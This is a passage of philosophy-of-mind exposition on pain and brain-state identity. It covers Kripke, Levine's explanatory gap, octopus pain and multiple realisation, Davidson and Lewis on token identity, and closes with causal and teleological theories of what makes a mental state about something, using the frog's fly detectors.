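Place and Smart assumed that any identity scientists had to discover could have been false. Kripke's argument starts by rejecting this assumption. A *rigid designator* is an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is a rigid designator, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not. If somebody else had invented bifocals, the description would have referred to that person, while the name would still have referred to Franklin. Franklin therefore might not have been the inventor of bifocals. But if two rigid designators refer to the same thing, there is no possible situation in which they refer to different things, because something would then not be itself. Astronomers had to discover that the Evening Star is the Morning Star, but this could not have been false, because both expressions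 are names for Venus.

Kripke applies this to pain:

1. "Pain" and "C-fibre firing" are both rigid designators.
2. If two rigid designators refer to the same thing, they do so necessarily.
3. So if pain is C-fibre firing, it is impossible for either to occur without the other.
4. It seems possible for either to occur without the other.
5. Anyone who believes in the identity must therefore explain why this seems possible when it is not.
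6. The explanation that works for other scientific identities does not work for pain.

The last step relies on a comparison with heat. Physicists say that heat is the motion of molecules, yet it seems that heat could have turned out to be something else. Kripke says that people who think they are imagining this are really imagining something other than heat that gives them the *sensation* of heat. That is possible, but it isn't a case of heat without molecular motion. This explanation doesn't work for pain. If someone imagines feeling pain when no C-fibres are firing, we can't say that she has only imagined something that feels like pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

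Kripke also puts the point in terms of what God would have had to do. To create heat, God needed only to set molecules moving. A fire would have been hot even with nobody there to feel it, and making creatures that feel the heat was a separate task. To create C-fibre firing, God needed only to make creatures with working C-fibres. It seems that God then also had to let the creatures feel the firing "as pain, and not as a tickle, or as warmth, or as nothing". But if pain and C-fibre firing were identical, God would have had nothing more to do.

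Kripke aims mainly at type identity but extends the argument to token identity. Let *A* be a particular pain that Jones had at six o'clock, and *B* the event in Jones's brain at that moment. It seems that *B* could have happened without Jones feeling anything, so the same reasoning applies. One way out is to say that *A* merely happened to be a pain, as Franklin merely happened to be an inventor. Lewis is committed to something like this, because he thinks a brain state has its causal role only because of the laws of nature and might have existed without that role. Kripke finds it absurd that the very pain someone is feeling now could have existed without being a pain. In a footnote, he says the argument applies to Thomas Nagel and Donald Davidson, who accepted token identity but not type identity. If the argument works, it also applies to Flanagan's view that every mental state is some bodily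 state or other.

The argument does not refute the identity, because its sixth step rules out only one way of explaining the appearance away. Godfrey-Smith suggests another way, that we imagine feelings by imagining having them and brains by imagining seeing them, and Kripke's point about heat does not rule it out. Kripke admitted that he could not convincingly answer some of the arguments *for* identity, did not conclude that people have souls, and called the mind–body problem "wide open and extremely confusing".

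### Levine's gap

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, accepts Kripke's intuition but draws a weaker conclusion from it, about what we can explain rather than what pain is. What people can imagine depends on what they know and understand, so it does not settle what is possible. Pain may be C-fibre firing, but even then we would not understand why C-fibre firing feels the way it does. Levine called this the explanatory gap.

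Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever makes mercury expand in a thermometer, makes some gases rise and causes sensations of warmth. Once physicists had explained how moving molecules do these things, there was nothing more to explain about heat itself. Physiologists could explain in a similar way how a needle excites nerve endings, how these excite the C-fibres and how the C-fibres make the hand pull back. That would explain what pain does. But pain also feels a certain way, and nothing about C-fibre firing seems to explain why it feels that way rather than some other way. Levine thinks this is why we can so easily imagine pain without C-fibre firing, or the reverse.

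Levine accepts that some facts may have no explanation. As far as he knew, nobody could derive the strength of gravity from anything more basic, and this didn't bother him. But he argues that we expect such facts at the bottom level of physics, whereas experience occurs only in highly organised systems, where materialists expect everything to be intelligible in terms of simpler things. Smart had made much the same complaint about the dualist's laws. Levine turns it against identity theorists, who wanted to avoid unexplained facts about complicated arrangements of nerve cells but seem to have ended up with some.

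The gap also makes it hard to know which identity is true. Levine imagines aliens who behave exactly as we do when hurt but have hydraulic nervous systems, in which valves open where our C-fibres would fire. Pain might be C-fibre firing, in which case the aliens never feel it. Or it might be a broader kind of state that includes both the firing and the opening of the valves. Everything we could observe in human beings fits both hypotheses. If we knew which feature of C-fibre firing made it hurt, we could check whether the opening of the valves had that feature too.

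Levine thought the gap was a real problem for materialism, though he did not conclude that materialism is false. The only solution he could see for materialists was to deny or dissolve the intuition he shared with Kripke. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he has since moved towards emergentism, the view that experience is a genuinely new feature of complex systems.

### Do identities need explaining?

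Some materialists reply, as they do about the first conscious fish, that an identity leaves nothing to explain. We can ask how astronomers found out that the Evening Star is the Morning Star, but not why the two always move together, since they are the same planet.

The reply is correct about identities that we already have reason to accept, but it gives us no reason to accept this one. On Place's account, we identify lightning with an electrical discharge because the discharge explains what people observe. C-fibre firing, or the state it stands in for, might likewise explain everything that people say and do when they are in pain, and for Place this would be enough. He thought that explaining introspection only required explaining how people learn to describe things and to add "it looks" or "it feels" when their usual descriptions may not fit. Levine thought that the feeling itself would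 still need explaining. The reply also leaves open whether pain is the firing of C-fibres or the broader state that the aliens share.

### Two concepts of one property

A more ambitious reply accepts that there is a gap but locates it in our concepts. On this view "pain" and "C-fibre firing" express two different concepts of a single property. So do "heat" and "molecular motion", and nobody finds heat mysterious any more, so the reply needs to say what is special about pain. Its defenders say that we think about our experiences using *phenomenal concepts*, which work differently from other concepts. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, describes several versions:

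- Brian Loar compares phenomenal concepts to the ability to recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. We recognise a cactus by the experience it gives us, which is different from the cactus, but we recognise pain by the pain itself.
- David Papineau thinks that a phenomenal concept contains the experience it refers to, rather as a quotation contains the words it quotes.
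- John Perry and others compare phenomenal concepts to "now". A complete history of the universe would not tell its reader what time it is now, but that does not make the present moment something over and above the times in the history.

If any of these is right, someone could know everything about C-fibres and still be unable to work out that their firing is the state she thinks of as *this feeling*. She would find a gap even if pain and C-fibre firing were the same property. Materialists would then have explained why the link between the two seems inexplicable, though not why C-fibre firing hurts. They would also have explained, as Kripke asked, why pain and C-fibre firing seem separable when they aren't.

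Chalmers argues that no version can succeed. The physical facts have to explain why we have these special concepts, and the concepts have to explain our situation, including our knowledge that we are conscious. He tests both claims with zombies, which most defenders of the reply think are conceivable but impossible:

1. We can conceive of zombies who do not share our situation. A zombie who says "I am conscious" seems to be mistaken, or at least to have less reason to believe it than we do.
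2. So either we can conceive of zombies who lack the special concepts, or we can conceive of zombies who have the concepts and still do not share our situation.
3. If we can conceive of zombies who lack the concepts, the physical facts do not explain why we have them, and there is a new gap.
4. If we can conceive of zombies who have the concepts but not our situation, the concepts do not explain our situation.

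Katalin Balog disputes the first step. She suggests that a zombie would use "consciousness" to refer to one of its brain states, and so would be saying something true when it called itself conscious. Chalmers asks us to imagine two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond how they function. The one who says no seems to be right, although a human who said the same would be wrong. Chalmers has the stronger argument, because once materialists agree that we can conceive of creatures with no experience, it is hard for them to deny that we are conceiving of creatures who are wrong about having it.

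Materialists could instead accept the new gap and insist that phenomenal concepts are physical anyway. Chalmers answers that they would then need a reason to think something can be physical despite such a gap, and if they had one, they could have applied it to pain from the start. So the theory of concepts may describe how a physical creature would come to be puzzled by its own experiences, but it adds little to the case that experiences are brain states. Materialists still have to rely on Smart's appeal to simplicity or Lewis's argument from causes to make that case.

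### Explaining pain and feeling that one understands it

The gap may matter less if explaining something is different from feeling that one understands it. *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (McKilliam, 2025) gives the example of a four-year-old who asks why snowflakes have six sides. The true answer involves the angle between the hydrogen atoms in a water molecule, and it doesn't help her understand. If she hears that elf-like creatures make snowflakes and are fond of the number six, she may feel that she understands perfectly. The feeling is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

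Philosophers of science tend to judge explanations by whether they help people predict and control things. Suppose anaesthetists discovered a brain state that let them predict exactly when a patient would be in pain, and prevent the pain. By this standard they would have explained pain, even if everyone still found it baffling that being in that state hurt.

McKilliam says this sidesteps the philosophers' problem. Levine and Chalmers want the facts about experience to follow from the physical facts, so that an ideal reasoner could work them out. A satisfying feeling isn't enough for them. The child will understand snowflakes once she learns some chemistry, but nobody knows what we would have to learn to see why a brain state hurts.

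Levine's aliens are a problem even by the standard of the philosophers of science, because a discovery about human pain would not let us predict whether a creature with valves can feel pain. McKilliam thinks researchers should worry more about cases like this, where they cannot rely on anyone's reports. Existing theories are of limited help because most are designed to explain either what makes a mental state conscious or what makes a creature conscious, and do little to answer the other question. We can use global workspace theory to work out which of a person's perceptions are conscious, but not whether a garden snail has a workspace, although information spreads widely through a snail's nervous system too. Björn Merker's theory, which ties consciousness to a simple model of the self in the midbrain, has the opposite problem. It suggests that insects are probably conscious, but it is unclear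 which of a person's perceptions would be conscious if the theory were true.

### What a true identity would explain

Suppose that scientists identify the brain state that should replace C-fibre firing in the theory, and that pain is that state. Kripke imagined that God could have let creatures feel C-fibre firing as a tickle, or feel nothing. The first possibility concerns the character of the experience, and the second concerns whether there is any experience. If pain is the brain state, neither is possible, because a creature in that state must have an experience and the experience must be pain. But if Levine is right, the identity would not help us understand why there is an experience or why it is pain.

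An identity between pain and a brain state would also explain the capacity to feel *pain*. A person in dreamless sleep has this capacity because her nervous system can still enter that state, and physiologists could find out what keeps it able to do so. But the identity would not explain the capacity for experience in general. A few people are born unable to feel pain, yet they see and hear, and the identity does not tell us what makes them conscious. Seeing red and smelling smoke would need identities of their own. When asked what distinguishes the brain processes that are experiences from those that are not, Smart could only say that it was "at present unknown".

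A long enough list of identities might reveal what conscious states have in common. Gold is the element with atomic number 79 and silver the one with atomic number 47, and anyone who sees the pattern learns something about what an element is. The anaesthetised patient's C-fibres fire but he feels nothing, so the brain state that is pain must include something that the anaesthetic has removed. If the states that are seeing red and smelling smoke include the same thing, it could be the field that Bayne believes in, and the list would help to explain the general capacity as well as particular experiences. If they have nothing interesting in common, as the building-block model allows, there may be no general explanation.

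Levine describes a proposal from some *functionalists*, who define mental states by what they do and not by what they are made of. They were troubled by the idea that two people might function alike but experience colours differently, so that a ripe apple looks to one the way a cucumber looks to the other. They suggested that the right organisation is enough to make a creature conscious, while the physical stuff that realises that organisation determines how its experiences feel. A theory of organisation would then explain why there is any experience, and type identity would explain its character.

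This theory clearly requires different explanations for the two facts, but it does not make either fact easy to explain. Ned Block imagined the population of China organised to carry out all the functions of a mind in pain. It is doubtful that the nation would feel anything, so we can ask why organisation should produce experience, just as we can ask why C-fibre firing should. If the feel of pain depends on physical make-up, there must be some fact about how much a creature's nerves can differ from ours before its pain feels different. Levine could not think of any evidence that would establish what that fact is.

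## Pain in an octopus: can different brains share a mental state?

Levine used imaginary aliens to ask whether a creature without our kind of nerves could feel pain, while Hilary Putnam used the octopus. An octopus is a mollusc, like a snail, and its large brain evolved separately from ours. If an octopus can feel pain without its brain ever being in the state that human brains are in during pain, then pain is not that brain state. Putnam published this argument in 1967 and later reprinted it as *The nature of mental states* (1975).

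To say what pain is, a type identity theorist has to find a physical and chemical state that occurs in every animal in pain, whether mammal, reptile or mollusc. No physically possible creature that cannot feel pain may have a brain in that state. Putnam admitted that such a state might exist. Octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes from different kinds of cells, so evolution might also have produced the same pain state twice. But type identity theorists make the same claim about every psychological state. If octopuses and mammals share even one psychological state, such as hunger, and its physical basis differs between them, the general theory is false. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that such a case exists.

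The argument is therefore sound only if octopuses share a mental state with us and the physical states involved are of different kinds.

### Do octopuses feel pain?

Putnam took it as certain that octopuses feel pain. Pulling away from harm is poor evidence of pain, because even a severed octopus arm pulls away from a pinch or acid. The biologist Robyn Crook looked for stronger evidence in a 2021 study. According to Scientific American's *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain*, Crook's method is a common way to find out whether mice and rats are in pain.

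Each octopus first explored a tank with a spotted chamber at one end and a striped one at the other, and Crook noted which it preferred. The next day she ran one of two experiments on it:

- **Avoiding pain.** Crook injected dilute acetic acid into one arm and shut the octopus in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. Other octopuses got harmless salt water instead.
- **Seeking relief.** Crook injected acid or salt water and shut the octopus in its preferred chamber. She then injected lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, at the same spot and shut the octopus in the other chamber.

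A few hours later the octopuses could again go where they liked. Those given only acid now avoided the chamber they had preferred, while those given only salt water kept their preference. Those given acid and then lidocaine preferred the chamber where the lidocaine had taken effect. Lidocaine did not change the preferences of octopuses that had not been given acid, so they did not seem to find it pleasant in itself. The octopuses given acid also groomed the spot where it had gone in and stripped away a little skin with their beaks.

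Schnell, Browning and colleagues point out in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* that Crook's second experiment lacked a control group of octopuses that received acid, then salt water instead of lidocaine, before going into the other chamber. Without that group, we can't tell whether the octopuses were seeking relief or just avoiding the chamber where the acid had hurt them, since there were only two chambers to choose from.

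The avoidance finding is more secure, and it fits much other evidence. Schnell and colleagues reviewed more than 120 studies of octopuses and their relatives, using eight criteria, including tending wounds, learning in complex ways and having nerves that carry signals of damage to the brain. They have high or very high confidence that octopuses meet six of the eight, but only medium confidence that octopuses value pain relief, the criterion that Crook's second experiment was about.

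More recently, Copio, Schulz and Ragsdale (2026), in *Assessing local anesthesia in Octopus bimaculoides to provide analgesia*, tested local anaesthetics on another species after arm surgery. The octopuses changed how they held their arms and moved just after the operation, but recovered within 72 hours whether they had received an anaesthetic or salt water. This is weak evidence that the animals felt no pain, because the drugs may have failed to work.

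None of these experiments shows directly that an octopus feels anything. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, note that Crook also recorded more than half an hour of activity in the nerves that run from the arms to the brain, but only after removing the brain. The recordings show that the arms keep sending signals, but not what the brain does with them. Still, the evidence as a whole makes it reasonable to believe that octopuses can feel pain, and British law has recognised them as sentient since 2022.

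### One mental kind, two physical kinds

The octopus nervous system is unlike ours. According to Schnell and colleagues, the brain has about 170 million nerve cells and the arms about 300 million. Only about 140,000 nerve cells carry sensory information from the arms to the brain, so the arms must do much of the processing themselves. Researchers have found no direct counterpart of the cerebral cortex. The vertical lobe, the part of the brain that matters most for learning, works more like the hippocampus, which mammals need for memory, than like the cortex.

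Suppose, then, that pain goes with one kind of neural activity in mammals, M, and with another kind in octopuses, O. Here are four individual pains:

| Individual event | Mental kind | Physical kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's toothache on Monday | Pain | M |
| Ben's burnt hand on Tuesday | Pain | M |
| One octopus's stung arm on Monday | Pain | O |
| Another octopus's stung arm on Tuesday | Pain | O |

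Type identity requires the kinds in the middle and right-hand columns to be the same. Pain would have to be M because of Anna and Ben, and O because of the octopuses. But M and O are different kinds, so pain can't be both. Token identity requires only that each row describe one event. Anna's toothache is a particular event of kind M and the first octopus's pain is one of kind O, and these facts don't conflict.

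The table shows that token identity is compatible with multiple realisation, but it does not show that token identity is true. Putnam proposed that pain is a *functional state* of the whole organism, defined by how it relates to what the animal senses, what it does and its other states. He did not use the octopus to argue for token identity, and he pointed out that even a body joined to a soul could have such a functional state. Token identity therefore needs a separate argument, and philosophers have offered several.

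### Why there are sciences other than physics

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that what Putnam had noticed about pain is normal in science. His example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and hoard the other. Every exchange of money is a physical event, but it may involve a string of shells, a banknote or a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covered all such exchanges would be a long list of unrelated things joined by "or", and physics has no term for the interesting property they share.

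To see what this means for pain, take the rough psychological law that animals in pain learn to avoid the place where it happened. On the traditional view of reduction, physics would have to supply a law of its own to match:

- Psychological law: *S*₁ → *S*₂ (pain leads to avoidance).
- Bridge laws: *S*₁ ↔ *P*₁ and *S*₂ ↔ *P*₂, where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are physical kinds.
- Physical law: *P*₁ → *P*₂.

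If pain is M in mammals and O in octopuses, the first bridge law must become *S*₁ ↔ (M or O). Fodor denies that "M or O" is a natural kind, meaning a kind that figures in laws. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. But nobody would call it a law that "sunlight on green plants or friction" produces "carbohydrates or heat".

Fodor concludes that psychology can be about physical events without its kinds matching those of neurology or physics. Scientists can still explain how each animal follows the psychological law, by one mechanism in a mammal and another in an octopus. Fodor thinks the real point of reduction is to find such mechanisms. He also thinks his view explains why psychological laws have exceptions. If the octopus mechanism fails, an octopus in pain may fail to learn, without any exception to the laws of physics.

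Fodor allowed that every psychological kind might turn out to correspond to one physical kind, but he thought this very unlikely. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (1999), the philosopher Elliott Sober objects that the argument weakens reductionism less than people suppose. He separates the claim that physics can explain every law of the other sciences from the claim that it can explain every particular occurrence they explain. The octopus example does not seem to threaten the second claim. Even if pain has no single physical basis, neuroscientists might still explain completely why this octopus avoided this chamber.

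### Davidson's proof

Donald Davidson reached token identity by another route in *Mental Events* (1970). He started from three principles that seem to conflict:

1. Some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them. A decision makes an arm move, and an approaching ship makes a sailor believe that a ship is approaching.
2. If one event causes another, some strict law covers the two events.
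3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events as such.

Davidson argues that decisions can cause movements even if causes require laws and there are no laws about decisions. On his view, events cause one another however we describe them, but fall under a law only when we describe them in the right terms. Suppose that the storm Anna mentioned in a letter blew down a tree. The storm falls under laws about wind pressure, though there are no laws about things people mention in letters.

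Suppose that a decision caused an arm to move. By the second principle, some strict law covers the two events. By the third, this law cannot describe the decision in mental terms, so it must use physical ones. The decision therefore has a physical description, and Davidson counts any event with a physical description as a physical event. So the decision is a physical event, although such decisions may not all belong to a single physical kind.

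Davidson spends most of his paper defending the third principle. Suppose someone tries to define the belief that there is life on Mars as a tendency to say "yes" when asked. The definition works only for people who understand English, take the sounds as a question and mean to answer it, and each of these conditions brings in another mental state. We also have to interpret a person's beliefs and desires together, as mostly consistent and reasonable. Physicists don't have to do this when they describe a nerve cell. Davidson therefore thinks that no strict law could connect mental and physical descriptions of a person.

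This argument is about beliefs, desires and decisions, and it does not carry over easily to pain, because a toothache does not have to be reasonable or fit with Anna's other toothaches. Davidson identifies the mental by verbs such as "believe" and "intend", and he wonders whether feeling a pain counts as mental by this test. He shows that it does, but only by a trick that makes every other event count as mental too. Even the collision of two distant stars has a mental description if it happens just as Jones notices a pencil rolling across a desk. The trick gives no reason to think that strict laws about pain are impossible. If there were such laws, the law connecting a pain to a wince might be stated in terms of pain, and the proof would fail for pain. Lewis's argument from causes supports token identity better here, since it starts from what pain typically does.

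### Pain for people and pain for Martians

Lewis did not think octopus pain refuted type identity. He compared pain to the winning number in a lottery, which can be one number this week and another next week. Pain might likewise be one physical state in humans and another in octopuses. Each species would then have its own type identity, and we could still learn what human pain is by studying human brains.

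In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis tested this idea on two imaginary characters. The Martian has a hydraulic mind. Injuring him inflates small cavities in his feet, and he groans and tries to make it stop, as we would. The madman is human and has the brain state that is pain in other people, but in him it is caused by exercise on an empty stomach. It makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he doesn't want it to stop. Lewis wanted a theory on which both are in pain, so he couldn't define pain by its physical make-up, which would exclude the Martian, or only by its causes and effects in each individual, which would exclude the madman.

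Lewis answers that someone is in pain if they are in the state that *typically* plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. For the Martian, that population is Martians. For the madman, it is human beings, most of whom wince and complain when they are in that state. Lewis gives four considerations for choosing a population: it should preferably be ours, since "pain" is our word; it should include the individual; the individual should not be exceptional in it; and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. These can conflict, as they do for the madman, who is exceptional in his own species.

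Suppose everyone died except the madman and a few people like him, who then founded a new population. His brain state would no longer typically play the role of pain in the people around him. On Lewis's account, it might then stop being pain, even though nothing in his head had changed. It is hard to believe that how he feels could depend on whether other people had died.

The objection that Lewis leaves out the feeling of pain applies here too. Some philosophers put this objection in terms of *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience. Lewis replies in a postscript that they are only talking about pain "and various aspects of its functional role". Part of that role is to make people judge that they are in pain and recognise pain when it recurs. This explains why people talk about how pain feels, but the objectors wanted an explanation of the feeling itself.

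### Is pain like jade?

Jaegwon Kim argued in 1992 that multiple realisation should make us doubt whether pain is a scientific kind. His example was jade, a name jewellers use for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist tested a hundred pieces of jade and they all happened to be jadeite, she would learn little about nephrite. She can't safely generalise about jade, so jade is not a good kind for geology.

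Kim thought that pain faces the same problem if it is M in mammals and O in octopuses. If the physical differences are deep, what scientists learn about M gives them little reason to expect the same of O, and pain is not a kind that science can use. Alternatively, pain divides into human pain, octopus pain and so on, each with its own science and its own reduction. Either way, there is no single science of pain separate from the sciences of the brain. Ruth Millikan similarly argues in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* that if psychological terms name functional properties with many physical realisations, then the psychologies of humans, apes, Martians and robots must be different sciences.

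Research on octopuses offers some support to both sides. Crook gave octopuses a test developed for rodents and found that they behaved as rodents do, so at least one generalisation about pain seems to hold across very different brains. But Putnam himself remarked that some of this agreement is guaranteed, because we decide which animals are thirsty or in pain by looking for similar behaviour. Generalisations about drugs depend more on physical details. Copio and colleagues found that an anaesthetic that works in a mammal may not work in an octopus, as Kim's view would lead us to expect. Pain may be a useful kind for only some scientific purposes.

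### Comparing like with like

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that philosophers had been comparing minds and brains at different levels of detail. The philosophers counted human hunger and octopus hunger as the same mental state because both make an animal look for food, ignoring everything else about how the two species behave when hungry. But they counted the brain states as different because of details that neuroscientists often ignore. Neuroscientists regularly use the same name for a brain area in different species, and treat what they learn about it in a monkey as evidence about people. The mismatch between mental states and brain states disappears if we describe both at the same level of detail. Humans and octopuses may then share both kinds of state under a coarse description and neither under a detailed one.

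Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro developed this objection in a 2016 book. They argued that physical differences amount to multiple realisation only if they change *how* something does its job. Steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design remove a cork in the same way, while a device that pumps air in beneath the cork removes it in a different way. On this view, pain is multiply realised in humans and octopuses only if their brains produce it in different ways, and a physical difference between the brains is not enough.

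*Identification of molecular nociceptors in Octopus vulgaris* describes the ability to detect harmful stimuli as conserved in almost all animals. Schnell and colleagues quote a suggestion by Benyamin Hochner and others that octopuses and mammals evolved similar networks for learning and memory. If pain depends on a certain pattern of connections, M and O could be two versions of one neural kind, as octopus and mammal eyes are two versions of one kind of eye. A type identity theorist would then have to describe pain more abstractly than as C-fibre firing, which would make the identity theory more like Putnam's functionalism.

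The objection is especially important for the phenomenal character of pain. If "pain" means a state with a certain role, the evidence that octopuses have it is fairly good, and multiple realisation is a serious possibility. But nobody has any evidence that octopuses have a state that feels exactly like Anna's toothache. Her pain and the octopus's might both feel bad but otherwise be as different as a burn and an itch. The octopus is therefore a much bigger problem for a type identity for pain in general than for one for a precise way of feeling. This fits Flanagan's position, which allows type identity for sensations within a species but not for thoughts.

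### What is an event?

Token identity is appealing because one can hold that every pain is physical without finding a physical kind for pain, but it is much harder to defend on Kim's view of events. On this view, an event is an object's having a property at a time, such as Anna's being in pain at noon. Two events are identical only if they involve the same object, property and time.

Take the rows of the table again, and suppose that each pain is identical with a neural event:

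1. [Anna, pain, Monday noon] = [Anna, M, Monday noon].
2. So pain = M, because identical events involve the same property.
3. [octopus, pain, Monday noon] = [octopus, O, Monday noon].
4. So pain = O, for the same reason.
5. So M = O, which contradicts the assumption that they are different kinds.

On Kim's view of events, identical events must involve identical properties, whereas Fodor said they presumably need not. If Kim is right, token identity for even one pain requires identical properties, so it cannot hold for both Anna and the octopus unless M and O are the same.

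Davidson knew of Kim's view and rejected it. For Davidson, an event is a particular thing that happens once, like the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79, and can be described in many ways. The eruption was also the cause of Pompeii's destruction, but it doesn't follow that being an eruption is the same property as being a cause of destruction. In the same way, one event in Anna could be both a pain and an instance of M. This seems a natural way to talk about eruptions, and it keeps token identity separate from type identity. A follower of Kim could instead say that M and O *realise* pain rather than being identical with it, but that would give up token identity. Another option is to follow Lewis and replace pain with human pain and octopus pain, which means accepting a type identity for each species.

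### Physical, but why painful?

Davidson's view of events saves token identity, but it leaves the relation between an event's neural and mental properties unexplained. If Anna's toothache is one event with both a neural property and the property of hurting, then the event that hurts is the event in her brain. Token identity doesn't explain why that event hurts rather than tickles, or why it feels like anything. Type identity, if true, would at least guarantee that every brain state of the same kind hurts, whereas token identity alone allows Anna's brain to be in state M again without pain.

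Davidson adds that the mental supervenes on the physical. This means that exact physical duplicates cannot differ mentally, but it leaves open which physical features matter. Davidson notes that even if every mental event is physical, someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might still be unable to predict or explain a single mental event *as* mental.

Fodor's account of the evidence for token identity faces the same problem. He says we can have good evidence that different neural events belong to one mental kind if we can show that they share whatever makes an event belong to that kind. If an event is a pain because of its effect on behaviour, neuroscientists could show this by explaining how M makes Anna avoid her dentist and how O makes the octopus avoid a chamber. But if an event is a pain because of how it feels, they would have to show that M and O feel alike, which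 explaining the behaviour would not do.

Token identity may suit claims about the capacity for consciousness better than claims about the content of experience. Flanagan's claim that this capacity evolved requires experiences to be part of the natural world, so that having them can affect an animal's survival. Token identity is enough for that. If an octopus's pain is a physical event, it can make the octopus avoid a chamber, whether or not other species feel pain in the same way. A claim that a certain character of experience *is* a certain brain state requires much more than token identity, because it identifies a kind of experience with a kind of brain state.

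Yet token identity does not explain the capacity either. Stones undergo physical events too, so the fact that every experience is a physical event doesn't explain why octopuses have experiences and stones do not. To explain that, we need to know what octopuses and people have in common, which is again a question about kinds. Putnam proposed that *being able* to feel pain consists in having a certain functional organisation, including preferences, an ability to learn from experience and sensors that normally respond to damage. On his account, *being in* pain consists in receiving certain signals from those sensors. An octopus that is not in pain has the organisation but is not receiving those signals. If Putnam was right, biologists could explain the capacity for pain by explaining how such an organisation evolved and how nerve cells maintain it in different ways in mammals and octopuses.

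Putnam's account of the organisation, rather than token identity, would provide the explanation here, though it still leaves Levine's gap open. Token identity suits a claim about capacity better than a claim about content only because the capacity claim requires experiences to be physical events but doesn't require the physical facts about them to explain how they feel.

Even the claim that each particular thought is identical with a brain event may be too strong. Tyler Burge has objected that this cannot be so if what the thought is about depends partly on the world outside. Kripke's argument against identity also applies to particular pains, not only to kinds of pain.

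## A frog's fly and a patient's arthritis: what makes a mental state about something

A frog hunts by sight and catches only things that move. It will starve surrounded by motionless flies, but it will jump at a dangled scrap of meat or almost any other small moving object. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded the signals that single fibres in the optic nerve carry from the frog's eye to its brain. While recording, they used a magnet to move objects around the inside of a grey metal dome in front of the eye.

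Most of the fibres fell into four groups. One group responded to sharp edges, another to moving edges and a third to dimming light. The fourth, which the experimenters called convexity detectors, responded to small dark objects with curved outlines but not to long straight edges. In one test, a convexity detector did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

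We naturally say that these fibres signal flies, although their activity is a series of electrical pulses, which are not obviously about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of what makes a state represent anything at all from the question of what makes it represent one thing rather than another. These resemble the questions of why there is any experience and why it has its particular character, but they are different, because a fibre could carry a signal about flies in a frog that felt nothing. A theory of representation also has to explain how a state can be wrong, because a frog that jumps at a pellet seems to have made a mistake, something a stone rolling downhill cannot do.

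### A theory with no room for mistakes

The simplest theory is that a state means whatever causes it. Suppose that a state S of the frog's brain makes it snap 100 times in a day, and that flies cause S 80 times, edible beetles 10 times and an experimenter's black pellets 10 times. If S means "fly", the frog was right 80 times. If S means "food", it was wrong only about the pellets. But if S means whatever causes it, S means "fly or beetle or pellet", and the frog was right every time.

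On this theory the frog could never be wrong, because anything that fooled it would become part of what S means. Likewise, if Joan takes a small fox for a cat, the theory implies that her belief was about "a cat or a small fox" all along, and so was true. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in the unwanted meaning.

Saying that S means whatever *usually* causes it does not help. If the frog moved to a laboratory where it saw 95 pellets for every 5 flies, S would come to mean "pellet", and the frog would be mistaken whenever it caught a fly. Even in the pond, small dark moving things caused S more often than flies did, 100 times out of 100. We could instead count only what causes S in ideal conditions, but it is hard to define those conditions without saying that they are the ones in which the frog gets it right.

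### Three repairs

Fred Dretske started from the idea of *indication*. One state indicates another if the second obtains and its probability, given the first state and certain background conditions, is 1. In the pond with the pellets, the probability that there is a fly when S occurs is only 0.8, so S does not indicate flies. A state also cannot indicate something that isn't there, so indication alone cannot account for error. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. On the usual account, a thing's function is what natural selection favoured it for doing, and a thing can fail to perform its function. A heart too damaged to pump blood still has the function of pumping it. If selection favoured S because it indicated flies to the frog's ancestors, S means "fly", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

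In 1986 Dretske himself raised a problem for this idea. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that point them down towards sediment with little oxygen, which is poisonous to the bacteria. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die. They have made a mistake if their magnets have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen. But the function may only be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case the magnets worked perfectly.

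The frog raises the same problem. Its eye detects flies only by detecting patterns of light, so a theory must explain why S is about something out in the pond and not about the light on the frog's retina. Dretske answered that a creature's states have definite contents only if it can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. An animal that first recognised flies by sight might learn to recognise them by their buzz, and later by some other sign. No fixed list of lights and sounds would then cover everything that could trigger its fly-detecting state, but all the triggers would still be signs of flies. If S is innate and the frog cannot learn new signs for it, S has no definite content on this account. This requirement seems too strict, because it rules out errors by any innate system of perception. Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

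A theory has to solve the disjunction problem and this problem of distance together. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober call the combined task "the hard problem" for theories that use only causes and probabilities. Chalmers uses that name for a different problem.

Fodor tried to explain what mental states are about without appealing to functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he published his solution, *asymmetric dependence*, in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Foxes make Joan think "cat" only because cats do. If cats stopped making her think "cat", foxes would stop too, but if she learned to recognise foxes, cats would still make her think it. Her thought is therefore about cats, and she is mistaken when a fox causes it. In general, a state is about the cause on which its other causes depend, as long as that cause does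 not depend on them.

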